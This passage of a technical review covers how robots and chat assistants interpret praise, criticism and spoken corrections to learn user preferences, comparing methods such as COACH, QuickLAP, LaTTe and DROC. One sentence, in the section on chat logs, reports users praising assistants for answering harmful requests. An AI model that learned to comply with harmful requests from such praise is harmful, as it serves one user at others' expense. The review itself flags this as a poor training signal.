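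The pragmatic learner averaged 42.8, the network 35.0 and the literal learner 34.7. Human learners in the original games had averaged 44.3.

The pragmatic learner came impressively close to the human figure, given that human learners had an advantage. Unlike the programs, they saw their score after each level, which told them something about the objects' values even when the teacher's message was useless. The comparison is also less exact because the two groups of teachers came from different recruitment services, and because human learners had to steer against the clock, while a program could calculate the best combination for its weights. A person who had understood the teacher perfectly might still have lost points while steering.

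The researchers also ran the programs on recorded games. In one version, a program received one human pair's messages in their original order, each with the trajectory the human learner had taken. In the other, it received messages drawn at random from the whole corpus and played 100 test levels after each update. They repeated the second version with messages of only one kind.

| Learner | Live, one teacher | Recorded, one teacher | Recorded, many teachers | Evaluations only | Descriptions only |
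|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 |
| Network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 |

All three learners scored higher with a live teacher than with a recorded one, by 4 to 5 points for the literal and pragmatic learners and almost 10 for the network. A live teacher can respond to the learner's own mistakes, while a recorded teacher is responding to someone else's. The statistical analysis supports this explanation. Live and recorded games did not differ significantly overall, but scores rose faster over the levels in live games (p = 0.02).

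The pragmatic learner's lead over the literal one is well supported. In an analysis that pooled live and recorded games, the estimated lead was 7.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The network was an estimated 3.8 points below the literal learner in the same analysis, but the interval ran from −11.8 to 4.3, so the order of those two is uncertain. Sumers and colleagues report that their two sentiment-based learners together beat the network, but most of that advantage seems to come from the pragmatic learner.

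The ranking also changes with the test. The network came last on recordings of one teacher, matched the literal learner in live play and outperformed it on messages from many teachers. Running only one of these tests would have given a different view of whether hand-written rules or training works better. Sumers and colleagues conclude that such systems need testing with live people.

Grice's rules helped with every kind of message, adding 11.7 points when the pragmatic learner received only evaluations, 15.0 with only instructions and 17.6 with only descriptions. Descriptions probably gained most because they include bare fragments, such as "pink circles", that the literal learner misreads. With evaluations alone, the network did best. It may have learned how much a typical "good job" is worth from training on true weights, while the regression gets that value from VADER's word list.

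Instructions were the least useful kind of message for both hand-built learners. The literal learner reached only 16.7 with them and the pragmatic learner 31.7. This fits the update rule, which also raises the weights of bad objects in a recommended corner, although the teacher usually has only the best objects there in mind.

### What language models have taken over

The literal learner depends on labelled utterances to train its classifier, and on phrases for corners and synonyms for colours, all made specifically for this game. Its sentiment tool is more general but doesn't take the task into account. Language models can now do each of these jobs from a written description of the task, and researchers have used them for different combinations of the jobs.

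*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and Di Nuovo, 2024) uses a language model to do the sorting. Its system, *Evaluative Corrective Guidance LAnguage as reInfoRcement (ECLAIR)*, turns spoken advice into evaluative feedback, corrective feedback or guidance for the next action. These categories resemble the chat game's evaluations and instructions, but they separate what the robot should have done from what it should do next. General descriptions such as "pink squares are valuable" have no category of their own. ECLAIR uses the sorted advice to adjust the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and does not estimate how much the person cares about each feature.

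QuickLAP, from 2025, does estimate feature weights. Abi Nader and colleagues replaced the word list and the sentiment score with two calls to a language model. Each call includes the person's words, the current weights, a description of the scene and the change in features her push caused. One call returns a relevance mask, with a 1 for each feature the remark concerns. The other returns a signed shift for each of those weights, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

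A bell-curve update still decides how much of the shift to accept. Leaving aside the part that comes from the push, the change in a feature's weight is

change = μ × v / (v + s)

where μ is the shift that the language model proposes, v is the prior variance of the weight and s is the variance that the program assigns to the remark. High confidence makes s small, so the weight moves by nearly the full shift. If s equals v, it moves by half. A 0 in the mask makes v tiny, which holds the weight almost still. In the chat game every remark had the same noise variance, so "pink squares are good" and a mumbled "ok I guess" counted as equally precise measurements. Here a vague "Stay away!" near both a puddle and a traffic cone can mark both features, with a cautious shift and middling confidence.

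The formula treats each feature separately, so a bystander feature gets credit only if the language model marks it or the push changes it. This relies heavily on the model, since the derivation assumes that its proposed shifts are right on average and that its confidence is well calibrated.

Abi Nader and colleagues also tested the mask alone. In a driving simulation with a cone and a puddle, a learner that used only pushes had a weight error of 0.59. The error fell to 0.30 when the mask determined which weights a push could change, and to 0.08 when the shift and confidence were added, though the last figure varied widely between phrasings. In the simulated arm task, where the full method more than halved the error, the mask alone made almost no difference (0.102 without it, 0.100 with it). These results suggest that knowing which feature a person means helps less than also knowing which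 way and how far to move its weight. The users were again simulated, and the language model always received information about what the push had done. An earlier version that received only the words performed worse.

Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) also dropped the regression in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*. One language model rewrites what a person says as a rule in plain English and stores it with the circumstances in which it applies, such as room type, lighting and whether people are present. Another reads the stored rules and a description of the current scene, then outputs four weights between 0 and 1, for an efficient route, distance from obstacles, distance from people and speed. A navigation program trained in advance for many different weightings then drives the robot.

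The researchers compared the language models' numbers with weights they had written by hand for 27 indoor scenes. The average error ranged from 0.10 for Mistral Large 2.1 to 0.44 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The hand-written weights were 0, 0.5 or 1, so an error of 0.44 is nearly the difference between "medium" and "maximum". The choice of model affected the error more than whether the model could write any number or only multiples of 0.1. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

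Twenty-four people also described how they would want a robot to move through pictured rooms, then rated the rules that two of the language models produced from their descriptions. They found the rules easy to interpret, with average ratings of 6.35 and 6.08 out of 7. They never saw a robot act on the weights, so the ratings show that people recognised their wishes in the text, but not whether the weights were right.

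On a real robot, a request to keep away from people raised the average distance from 1.01 to 1.25 metres in an office and from 1.42 to 2.01 metres in a home kitchen, over five runs each. But the robot in the kitchen also slowed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. When asked instead for an efficient route, it took a shorter path but again moved at 0.09 metres per second, and it kept 1.94 metres from people, almost as far as when asked to keep away. These averages can't show whether the language model had changed weights for features nobody mentioned or the navigation program had learned to link the behaviours in training.

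Dropping the regression also changes what happens when remarks conflict. Suppose a teacher says that pink squares are good, with a score of 15, and later that they are bad, with a score of −15. The regression gives a weight of zero, with less uncertainty than after either remark alone, because its uncertainty shrinks with every remark whether or not the scores agree. Sethuraman and colleagues instead have the language model delete the old rule and store the new one. This is better if the teacher has changed her mind, but it also means that one misheard sentence can erase a preference she had stated correctly. In the regression, many earlier remarks would outweigh the error.

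Both systems keep the feature list their designers wrote, whereas *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a method that changes the list in response to a correction. The two systems are also built around requests, in which the person says what she wants the robot to do differently. A bare "good job" contains no request and no feature words for a language model to work from, and neither system has a rule like the one that credits such praise to the whole past trajectory.

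## What praise and criticism reveal, and where they mislead

The regression in the previous section assumes that praise means high reward for what the learner has just done. Researchers had already found reasons to doubt this in experiments where people trained simulated dogs and small robots with sliders and buttons. Pressing a "good" button is much like saying "good job", because both express approval without naming a feature.

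### Three readings of "good job"

When the coffee arm's owner says "good job", the software could treat this as a rating of the run, a comparison with what the arm usually does, or a sign that this is the behaviour she wants to teach.

In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced *TAMER*, which uses ratings. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes TAMER as treating each piece of feedback as a sample of the person's reward for the action the learner has just taken. TAMER learns to predict this reward for every action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it does not add the rewards it expects later.

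MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people give an action the same rating each time. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock. In the first two runs, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, others an "alright" dog that took a needlessly long route around them, and others a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third run, every dog took the "alright" route, so all the trainers were judging the same first step.

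The step earned an average score of 9.8 from trainers whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. Individual scores varied widely, but the difference between the bad dog and each of the others was statistically significant (p < 0.01). No fixed reward for the step can explain both praise and punishment. The researchers had told trainers beforehand how good their dog was and shown them examples of all three levels, which may have encouraged them to compare.

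*Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH)*, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this result, treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of taking action a in situation s is Q, the total reward to expect after taking it, minus V, the total to expect from the learner's usual behaviour there. Suppose the arm can take paths worth 0.2, 0.8 and 2.3 to its owner. While it nearly always takes the worst path, the middle one has an advantage of about 0.6 and earns praise. Once it nearly always takes the best path, the middle one has an advantage of about −1.5 and earns criticism. The best path's advantage also falls towards zero as the arm adopts it, which could explain why trainers give less feedback as a learner improves.

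### How praise for an improvement can undo it

Those three values can come from the protective user in the first section, whose weights are 2 for distance, 2 for speed and −1 for height. Her robot arm has been swinging high over the laptop. On the latest run it stays slightly lower and farther away, and she says "good job", which gets a sentiment score of 15. The table compares what the arm would learn from a rating and from a comparison.

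| Path | Distance, speed, height | Her reward | Value learned from a rating of 15 | Value learned from a rating of −10 | Value learned from a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier run | 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.2 | 25.1 | −16.8 | −0.18 |
| Praised run | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.8 | 22.8 | −15.2 | −0.10 |
| Detour, not yet tried | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 2.3 | 17.0 | −11.3 | 0.10 |

The columns for ratings use the regression, which converts a score of 15 for the praised run into weights of about 7.0, 11.6 and 18.6. The weight for height is the largest because the run was still high. With these weights, the earlier run has the highest value, so praising the arm for improving makes it return to the path it had improved on.

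If she had judged the run by her final standard and given it −10, the regression would have ranked all three paths correctly, but it would also have given distance a negative weight.

The last column uses the update for physical corrections, with a step size of 1 and starting weights of zero. It subtracts the features of the earlier run from those of the praised one, which gives weights of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The ranking and both signs are right, but the weights for height and distance are equal in size, though she cares twice as much about distance. The arm learns nothing about speed because it was the same on both runs. The method also assumes that she was comparing the two runs. Some people in the video study by Hilpert and colleagues judged a robot against the task instead, so treating their praise as a comparison would misinterpret it.

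MacGlashan and colleagues saw a related failure on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot. Using TAMER and many quick rewards, they trained it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, then to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. When the trainer rewarded it once more for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the total TAMER had learned to predict, so the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for moving. The sentiment regression has the same weakness.

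With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. The robot learned five behaviours this way, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons, such as moving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew which teaching strategies suited COACH, so the result doesn't show how well an ordinary owner would do. COACH changes the probabilities of actions directly, without estimating why the person prefers them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to learning from raw pixels in Minecraft.

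### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked whether teachers expect a learner to collect rewards or to interpret them. In their example, a dog gets a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. A dog that understands the biscuits as signs walks straight indoors. One that only wants biscuits can enter a *positive reward cycle*, stepping back and forth and getting a biscuit for each step forward until the biscuits run out. An owner who expected the dog to collect biscuits would break the cycle by punishing steps backwards or by giving a biscuit only at the door.

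The researchers ran three sets of experiments to test whether teachers create such cycles. People judged single actions by virtual dogs, taught a dog programmed to improve, and taught live learning programs, some of which maximised reward while others interpreted it. In all three, people had a strong bias towards using feedback as communication. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern on the receiving side, where people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to be as effective as harmful ones.

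Ho and colleagues describe a learner that interprets feedback with Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(feedback | situations, actions, π*) × P(π*)

π* is the behaviour the teacher wants. In the simplest version, she rewards actions that match it and punishes the rest. This version avoids Fido's cycle but can't explain the dog-training study, where the same step earned praise or punishment depending on earlier runs. A learner that fits both results must allow for praise that means "better than before". To learn feature weights, a designer could replace π* with the weights w and estimate how likely a teacher with those weights would be to say "good job" about this run after seeing the previous one.

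### Encouragement and hints

People also praise a learner for reasons other than what it has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), untrained people controlled the reward signal of a simulated robot. They gave more positive than negative feedback, possibly to motivate the robot, and also used rewards to guide its next action. Thomaz and Breazeal discuss both habits at greater length in *Teachable Robots* (2008). When teachers had a separate button for encouragement, they used the reward signal less for that purpose, which suggests that some of the extra praise had been encouragement.

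Either habit can distort feature weights. Encouragement after a bad run raises the weights on whatever features the run contained. A hint such as "yes, good", given as the arm turns towards the detour, creates the same timing problem as an early "no" to the robotic dinosaur. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, which describes the game used in this research, recommends that a learner show what it intends to do, for example by looking at an object before reaching for it. This makes it easier to connect a person's "good" to a plan. Later versions of the game showed that treating positive and negative feedback differently can make learning more efficient.

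### Thanks and complaints in chat logs

Users of chat assistants give feedback without being asked, but they rarely praise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 300 conversations from a public log and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. They found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of these conversations. Only nine were positive, and the rest were 37 repeated or rephrased requests, 31 statements that the assistant was wrong, and 24 requests for clarification. The researchers suggest that correcting an assistant helps users get what they want, while thanking it does little for them. The teachers in the robot study had been asked to teach, which probably explains some of the difference.

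In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback. This count also includes rephrased requests and questions about missing details, so it is a poor measure of how often people are annoyed.

Language models have had trouble finding this feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, which marked 134 passages as feedback. Only 58 were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. It put just 38 in the right category, though it never confused praise with criticism. When the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave over 96 per cent of the feedback a 5. QuickLAP's weight update relies on this kind of self-reported confidence. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with worked examples. On their fully labelled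 conversations, 61 per cent of the messages it flagged were feedback, but it found only 36 per cent of all feedback. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The evidence that training on mined feedback helps is mixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on about 8,400 examples that users had responded to positively. A human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69 to 81.5 per cent of comparisons. However, the originals were base models that had not been trained as assistants. When GPT-4 judged the largest model, it preferred the trained version to the original in 78 per cent of comparisons after training on praised chats and in 75 per cent after training on random ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on chats of any kind.

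Liu and colleagues tried using the content of complaints as well as the fact that someone had complained. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, either with the complaint in view or from the original question alone, then trained two small models on the rewrites. With data from one chat log, Vicuna-7b scored 6.86 out of 10 on a test of short questions after training on rewrites that used the complaints, and 6.38 after training on the others. On longer, more complex questions, the rewrites that used the complaints led to a lower score, 23.4 compared with 28.0.

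Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) argued in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that automated judges had hidden the value of feedback. On 1,000 real cases, Gemini 3 Flash's revisions resolved the user's problem 89 per cent of the time when the model was given the complaint and 70 per cent when it wasn't. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model comparing the two revisions preferred the fixed one in just 34 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54 per cent for Qwen.

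This is a serious objection to the way Liu and colleagues compared answers, since they also relied on automated scores. But the newer study revised individual answers and did not train a model. Its automated check for whether a revision had fixed the problem also agreed poorly with human judgement on the real cases, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study also left out positive feedback, so it has no bearing on how to interpret praise.

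Most of this work uses feedback to learn whether a whole response was good, or how to repair it, rather than how much a user cares about particular features. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a complaint that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. Their filter kept only 47.9 per cent of the feedback, and it removed the kind that would be most useful for estimating one user's feature weights.

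Liu and colleagues also found users praising assistants for answering harmful requests. This praise may reflect what those users wanted, but it is a poor reason to give everyone similar answers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) captures personal preferences more closely by combining feedback with a user's long-term conversation history. It reports clear improvements for individual users, although the training data was fixed.

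### What to do with vague or doubtful remarks

Sarcasm can mislead a tool that scores words alone. It may score "Great, right over the keyboard" as praise because of the word "great". The software should check the remark against what happened and what the speaker does next, such as grabbing the arm. If these conflict with her words, it is safer to reduce the remark's influence than to reverse its sign, because she may be sincere. Suppose a feature has a weight of −10 with a variance of 25, and a remark about that feature alone scores 15. With the chat game's noise variance of 0.5, the weight jumps to 14.5. With a noise variance of 225, it moves only to −7.5, and later evidence can resolve the conflict.

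Politeness needs different treatment because a polite speaker isn't saying the opposite of what she means. Words such as "please", "sorry" and "thank you" should add little or nothing to the score. Some speakers are also warmer than others, so the software should learn each person's usual tone. If someone's remarks about ordinary runs average 10, a score of 5 is probably a mild complaint. But the average has to come from runs of known quality, or a long series of good runs will look like habitual flattery.

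What **silence** means depends on the teacher. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built learners that take teaching strategy into account, because some trainers use a lack of feedback as a signal. If a trainer comments on 80 per cent of good runs and 20 per cent of bad ones, her silence is four times as likely after a bad run. If the percentages are reversed, because she mostly comments on mistakes, silence is four times as likely after a good run. Until the software has identified which kind of trainer it has and established that she is watching, it should not change the weights when she says nothing.

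Some systems ignore praise that doesn't say what was good. The instructions for extracting feedback in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) allow an empty list when a user is satisfied but suggests nothing specific. This discards little feedback in chat, where praise is rare, but evaluations were the most common kind of remark in the game by Sumers and colleagues. Vague criticism can also be useful, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found when they planted errors in answers and gave two models different amounts of feedback.

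| What the feedback said | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 86% |
| The answer is wrong | 60% | 90% |
| What is wrong | 66% | 93% |
| How to fix it | 81% | 96% |

The coffee arm should compare a run that earns a "good job" with the previous run and give cautious credit only to the features that changed, rather than discard the praise. If nothing changed, the weights can stay as they are. If the arm moved both lower and farther from the laptop, it can't tell from the praise which change she liked. It can ask her, or change only its height on the next run and see how she reacts.

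## Deciding whether a correction changes one motion or the reward

Unlike "good job", "stay farther from the laptop" specifies what the coffee arm should change, but not how long the change should last. The software can adjust the path the arm is following, add a term to the planner's cost function for this task, retrain the policy that chooses the arm's movements, or make a lasting change to the feature weights or to a written rule that serves the same purpose. These options might look the same to the owner until the next task.

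| What the software changes | Effect on this run | What the next task inherits |
|---|---|---|
| The path | The arm swings wide of the laptop | Nothing |
| The planner's cost for this task | The arm keeps its distance even if it has to replan | Nothing, unless someone copies the term across |
| The policy | The arm moves differently, usually only after retraining | A new habit, with no weight that anyone can inspect |
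| Lasting weights or rules | The arm keeps its distance | The same preference, wherever the feature or rule applies |

Suppose the arm starts with the weights of the user in a hurry (1 for distance, 2 for speed, −1 for height), and the correction adds 1 to the distance weight. The detour now scores 2.3 and the direct path 1.9, so the arm takes the detour. If the addition is permanent, it does so every morning. If the addition expires with the task, the arm returns to the direct path the next morning, because that path again scores 1.7 and the detour 1.5.

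### Reshaping the path

Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues (2022), in *LATTE*, trained a neural network, LaTTe, to change a path based on a person's sentence. The network receives the sentence, the position and speed at 40 points along the path, and the positions and pictures of nearby objects. It outputs a new path point by point. A program generated all 100,000 examples. For each, it drew a random path, chose a sentence such as "drive further away from x", and used a hand-written force field to push the path into the correct shape.

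A separate setting, the *locality factor*, determines how much of the path a sentence affects. The user chooses it, so the software doesn't have to work out from the words whether "go slower" means here or everywhere. When ten people typed their own requests, they rated 46 per cent of the changes as better, 30 per cent as the same and 24 per cent as worse. Nearly half of their requests contained words that were not in the training sentences.

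Yow, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *ExTraCT*, separated understanding the sentence from changing the path. Their program lists the possible changes for the objects in the scene and describes each in stock phrases, such as "Keep a bigger distance from bowl". A small language model converts the remark and the phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program picks the closest phrase. A hand-written rule then moves the path:

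ξ_new = ξ_old + wF

F is a push on each point. For distance requests, it affects only points within a set radius of the object. The strength w is always 1, so "a bit farther" and "a lot farther" have the same effect.

On 65,261 of LaTTe's own examples, ExTraCT moved the path in the right direction 89 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for LaTTe. Almost all of the difference came from requests about distance to an object, where LaTTe scored 53 per cent, little better than guessing. In a simulated study with 15 people, participants preferred ExTraCT's path in 85.5 per cent of comparisons.

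ExTraCT sometimes did the opposite of what a person asked. For example, it matched "Stay further away from the pineapple" to "Stay close to pineapple", because the language model gives similar numbers to sentences that share most of their words. Yow and colleagues could see which phrase the program had chosen, and adding the missing phrases to its list fixed the wrong matches from the study. Each wrong match affected only one path, but the same mistake in a lasting reward weight would affect later paths too.

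A robot that changes only its path after a correction learns nothing about the person. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had a simulated user comment on a path 15 times. After each comment, the software chose the available path whose difference from the last one best matched the words. The paths improved but never became as good as the best possible ones. Because the software ignored all earlier comments, it could loop, for example by reducing distance when the user asked for speed and then reducing speed when the user asked for distance. A reward function learned from every comment so far should avoid this.

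### Adding to the planner's cost

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, changed what the planner was trying to achieve. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the planner looks for the path with the lowest total:

total cost = task cost + basic cost + language cost

The task cost draws the robot towards its goal, and the basic cost keeps it from colliding or exceeding its joint limits. A neural network produces the language cost from the sentence, a picture of the scene and the robot's position. In the training data for "stay away" requests, the language cost falls steadily as the robot gets farther from the object. While it stays in place, this cost has the same effect as adding a fixed amount to the weight on distance.

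A second network produces a *mask*, which marks the locations where the language cost applies, and the software uses the mask to classify the correction. If the mask covers the whole scene, the software treats the correction as a constraint, such as "go slower", and adds it to any earlier constraints. If the mask picks out a route, the software treats the correction as an intermediate goal, such as "go to the left of the bottle", and the planner suspends its original goal until the robot has reached the new one. A constraint lasts only until the task ends, because the published algorithm begins each task with an empty list, although Sharma and colleagues call the constraints permanent.

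The original planner failed on 6.4 per cent of the simulated problems because it could get stuck on the way to the goal. One language correction fixed 81 per cent of these failures, and a second raised this to 93 per cent. In a separate test of different kinds of request, the system succeeded with every change of speed and with 95 per cent of requests to stay away from an object, but with only 20 per cent of requests to go behind one. The requests that most resemble preferences were therefore among the easiest to carry out. But the tests measured whether the robot followed the request, not whether anyone would have wanted the same thing on the next task.

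### Changing the policy

In some robots, a neural network turns camera images and an instruction into movements, so there is no separate planner with a cost to edit. Yang and colleagues describe two ways of correcting robots with language that don't involve learning a reward. *Yell At Your Robot*, by Shi and colleagues, uses corrective commands to improve the policy through behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded actions. *No, to the Right*, by Cui and colleagues, uses language to correct a movement as it happens, while the person and the software share control of the arm.

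Retraining can make a correction last, but it is hard to predict what the network will learn from it. After several examples of "stay farther from the laptop", the network might learn to avoid laptops, to take a wider path at that end of the table, or to move cautiously whenever it carries a mug. A feature weight at least specifies which measurement the change applies to.

*RoboThink* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and has an AI agent rewrite its instruction. In one test, the robot's original instruction swapped two objects. Rewriting the instruction and retracing the movements already made raised the success rate from 52 to 88 per cent. A correct instruction alone wasn't enough once the robot had started on the wrong task, because the policy's training might not have included starting the right task partway through another. An agent gave the corrections in this test, and the policy learned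 nothing from them for later attempts.

### Storing what the person said

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that uses GPT-4 to classify a correction as being about the plan ("You should open the drawer first") or the details of a movement ("Move a little bit to the right"). GPT-4 then rewrites the plan or the code for the movement. When the robot has finished the task, GPT-4 summarises anything that might be useful again, and DROC saves the summary under the task's name.

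For a new task, the system searches for past tasks with a similar meaning, then compares pictures of the objects, because a grip that suits a long drawer handle may not suit a knob. It can retrieve facts about the robot and the user's preferences for any task. A remark about scissors, stored as "User wants stationery in white drawer", can guide the robot when someone later asks it to clean the table.

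On new tasks where a stored preference was relevant, DROC needed 0.5 corrections on average, compared with 1 for a version that only retrieved old plans. The researchers wrote the scenarios and ran each one three times. In separate tests of movement skills, three of the researchers acted as the users, so these results don't show how DROC would handle ordinary people's corrections.

DROC also stored "White shelf is full", which stops being true as soon as someone takes a book away, whereas a preference for the white drawer could last for years. The software needs to keep these two pieces of information for different lengths of time, although both may begin as a remark about where to put something.

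Later work has focused more on revising memories and following them. In *CarryOn* (2026), a user told a robot about a dietary preference, and the researchers restarted the program before asking it to "Make me a sandwich". The system kept preferences across conversations and followed revised ones in 20 of 24 subtasks. *TellOnce* (2026) addresses a similar problem with repeated corrections in coding assistants. Compliance rose from 55.0 per cent when the rules were put directly into the assistant's context to 70.1 per cent when each rule had a defined scope and a way to check whether the assistant had followed it.

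Lasting changes can also interfere with one another. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports a test with five successive stages, in which people's typed corrections changed how a robot arm represented its task. The paper's method kept performing well, while every comparison method got worse over the stages. For safety, participants watched the arm in simulation, because some of the comparison methods made it move erratically.

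### Which part of the motion was too slow

Suppose the coffee arm lifts the mug, moves it around the laptop and lowers it to the table, and its owner then says "that was too slow". She may mean the lowering, the movement around the laptop or the whole trip. If she had spoken when the arm was halfway around the laptop, she couldn't have meant the lowering, because it hadn't happened yet.

Sharma and colleagues trained their network to apply a speed change everywhere in the scene. LaTTe gives each point on the path its own speed, so a request like "Go slower when next to the fragile glasses" can change the speed only near the glasses. DROC prompts GPT-4 to decide whether a correction depends on the last interaction, the first one or neither. It treats "Keep going" as depending on the last interaction and "Move right a little bit" as depending on neither.

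Even if the software finds the right part of the motion, it may have no way to store the preference. Suppose the speeds for the three parts are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the speed feature is their average, 0.5. Lowering the mug at 0.6 and speeding up every part by 0.1 would both raise the average to 0.6. A single weight on speed would therefore reward both changes equally, although the second also moves the coffee past the laptop faster. The software can correct the current motion by changing only the last part, but storing the preference requires a separate feature for how fast the arm lowers things.

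### What the moment of a correction reveals

The timing of a correction is also evidence of what the person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied this with physical corrections, not speech. They used recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole, and people could take hold of it at any time. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following planned routes.

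The researchers trained a model to estimate how likely a person with a given goal would be to intervene at each moment, based on the arm's movement so far. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(goal | moment) ∝ P(moment | goal, motion)

If someone grabs the arm just as it turns away from the blue hole, the blue hole is more likely to be the goal than a hole the arm is still approaching normally. The model used seven features of the motion, including how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how easily an observer could guess where it was going. It predicted interventions better than a version based only on path efficiency, in the style of the Boltzmann-rational model.

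Combining the timing of a correction with where the person grabbed the arm and which way she first moved it improved the estimate of the goal for corrections in the first 90 per cent of the planned motion. When the researchers included later corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing also didn't help once the correction was over, because people usually let go very close to the right hole.

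Wang and Fitzgerald (*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, 2026) used 876 corrections from the same recordings to learn how good each moment of the robot's motion seemed to the person. One model assumed that the corrected motion was better than what the robot had planned to do next. Another assumed that the robot's motion had been getting steadily worse until the person stepped in. This second model, which used the period before the correction, predicted the time until an intervention with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for models that used the period after it, although the corrected motion was better evidence of the goal.

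Wang and Fitzgerald also compared neural networks with weighted sums of the same features. For the best method of inferring the goal, the error was 0.07 with a network and 1.57 with a weighted sum, where zero is a perfect match. This suggests that a linear reward may miss much of what makes people intervene, although most of these features described the quality of the motion, not household preferences such as distance from a laptop.

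Neither study changed how a robot behaved afterwards. The results also may not carry over directly to speech, because a push has to happen during the motion, while a spoken complaint takes time to put into words and may come after the motion has ended. A sudden "no!" is probably the closest spoken equivalent to a push. Modeling when people say "that was too slow" would require recordings of people talking.

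### How long a correction should last

One reason to store a correction is that people get tired of repeating it. In the laundry study by Barnard and colleagues, people reacted less to the robot's mistakes as the mistakes continued. If the coffee arm's owner asks for more distance three days in a row and then gives up, software that hasn't stored her requests could wrongly treat her silence on the fourth day as satisfaction.

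But she may have asked only because the mug was unusually full, or because the laptop belonged to a guest. If the software stores that request as a general preference, every later delivery takes longer. She may not notice the small delay, or may not realize that a remark she made weeks ago caused it. If the software instead fails to store a real preference, the error is easier to spot, because the arm passes close to the laptop again on the next run.

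The coffee example can put rough numbers on the choice. Taking the unnecessary detour costs the user in a hurry 0.2 in reward on each run (1.7 minus 1.5). Taking the direct path costs the protective user 0.4 (2.3 minus 1.9). If p is the probability that the wish is lasting, and nobody corrects the arm again, storing the request is better on average when

0.4p > 0.2(1 − p)

or when p is above one third. If the protective user would simply repeat herself the next morning, forgetting costs one bad run and one sentence, and it makes more sense to wait for stronger evidence.

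The software can also make both kinds of change at once. A temporary cost changes the arm's motion today, while a smaller update to the lasting weight records her request. Suppose the software uses QuickLAP's update rule, each request proposes raising the distance weight by 1, and the software treats each request as three times as uncertain as the initial weight. The first request raises the weight from 1 to 1.25, which is below the 1.33 needed for the detour, so the arm returns to its normal path tomorrow. A second request raises the weight to 1.45, and the detour becomes the normal path. The number of requests needed depends on the chosen uncertainty, but repeated requests can gradually change the arm's default path even if no one says "always".

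Phrases like "always", "just this once" and "while it's full" specify how long a request applies, so the software should give them more influence than its default rule. The speaker's likely planning horizon is also evidence, since someone thinking only about this delivery may choose different words from someone teaching the arm for the future. When the words don't make clear how long the request applies and a mistake would be serious, the arm can ask, "Should I do this every time?"

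Checking the facts helps in some cases. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) describes an agent that treats a user's correction as a hypothesis until the agent's observations support or contradict it. The software could use a camera to check that a mug is full and then limit the request to full mugs, but it couldn't use the camera to check whether the owner would want the same distance with an empty one.

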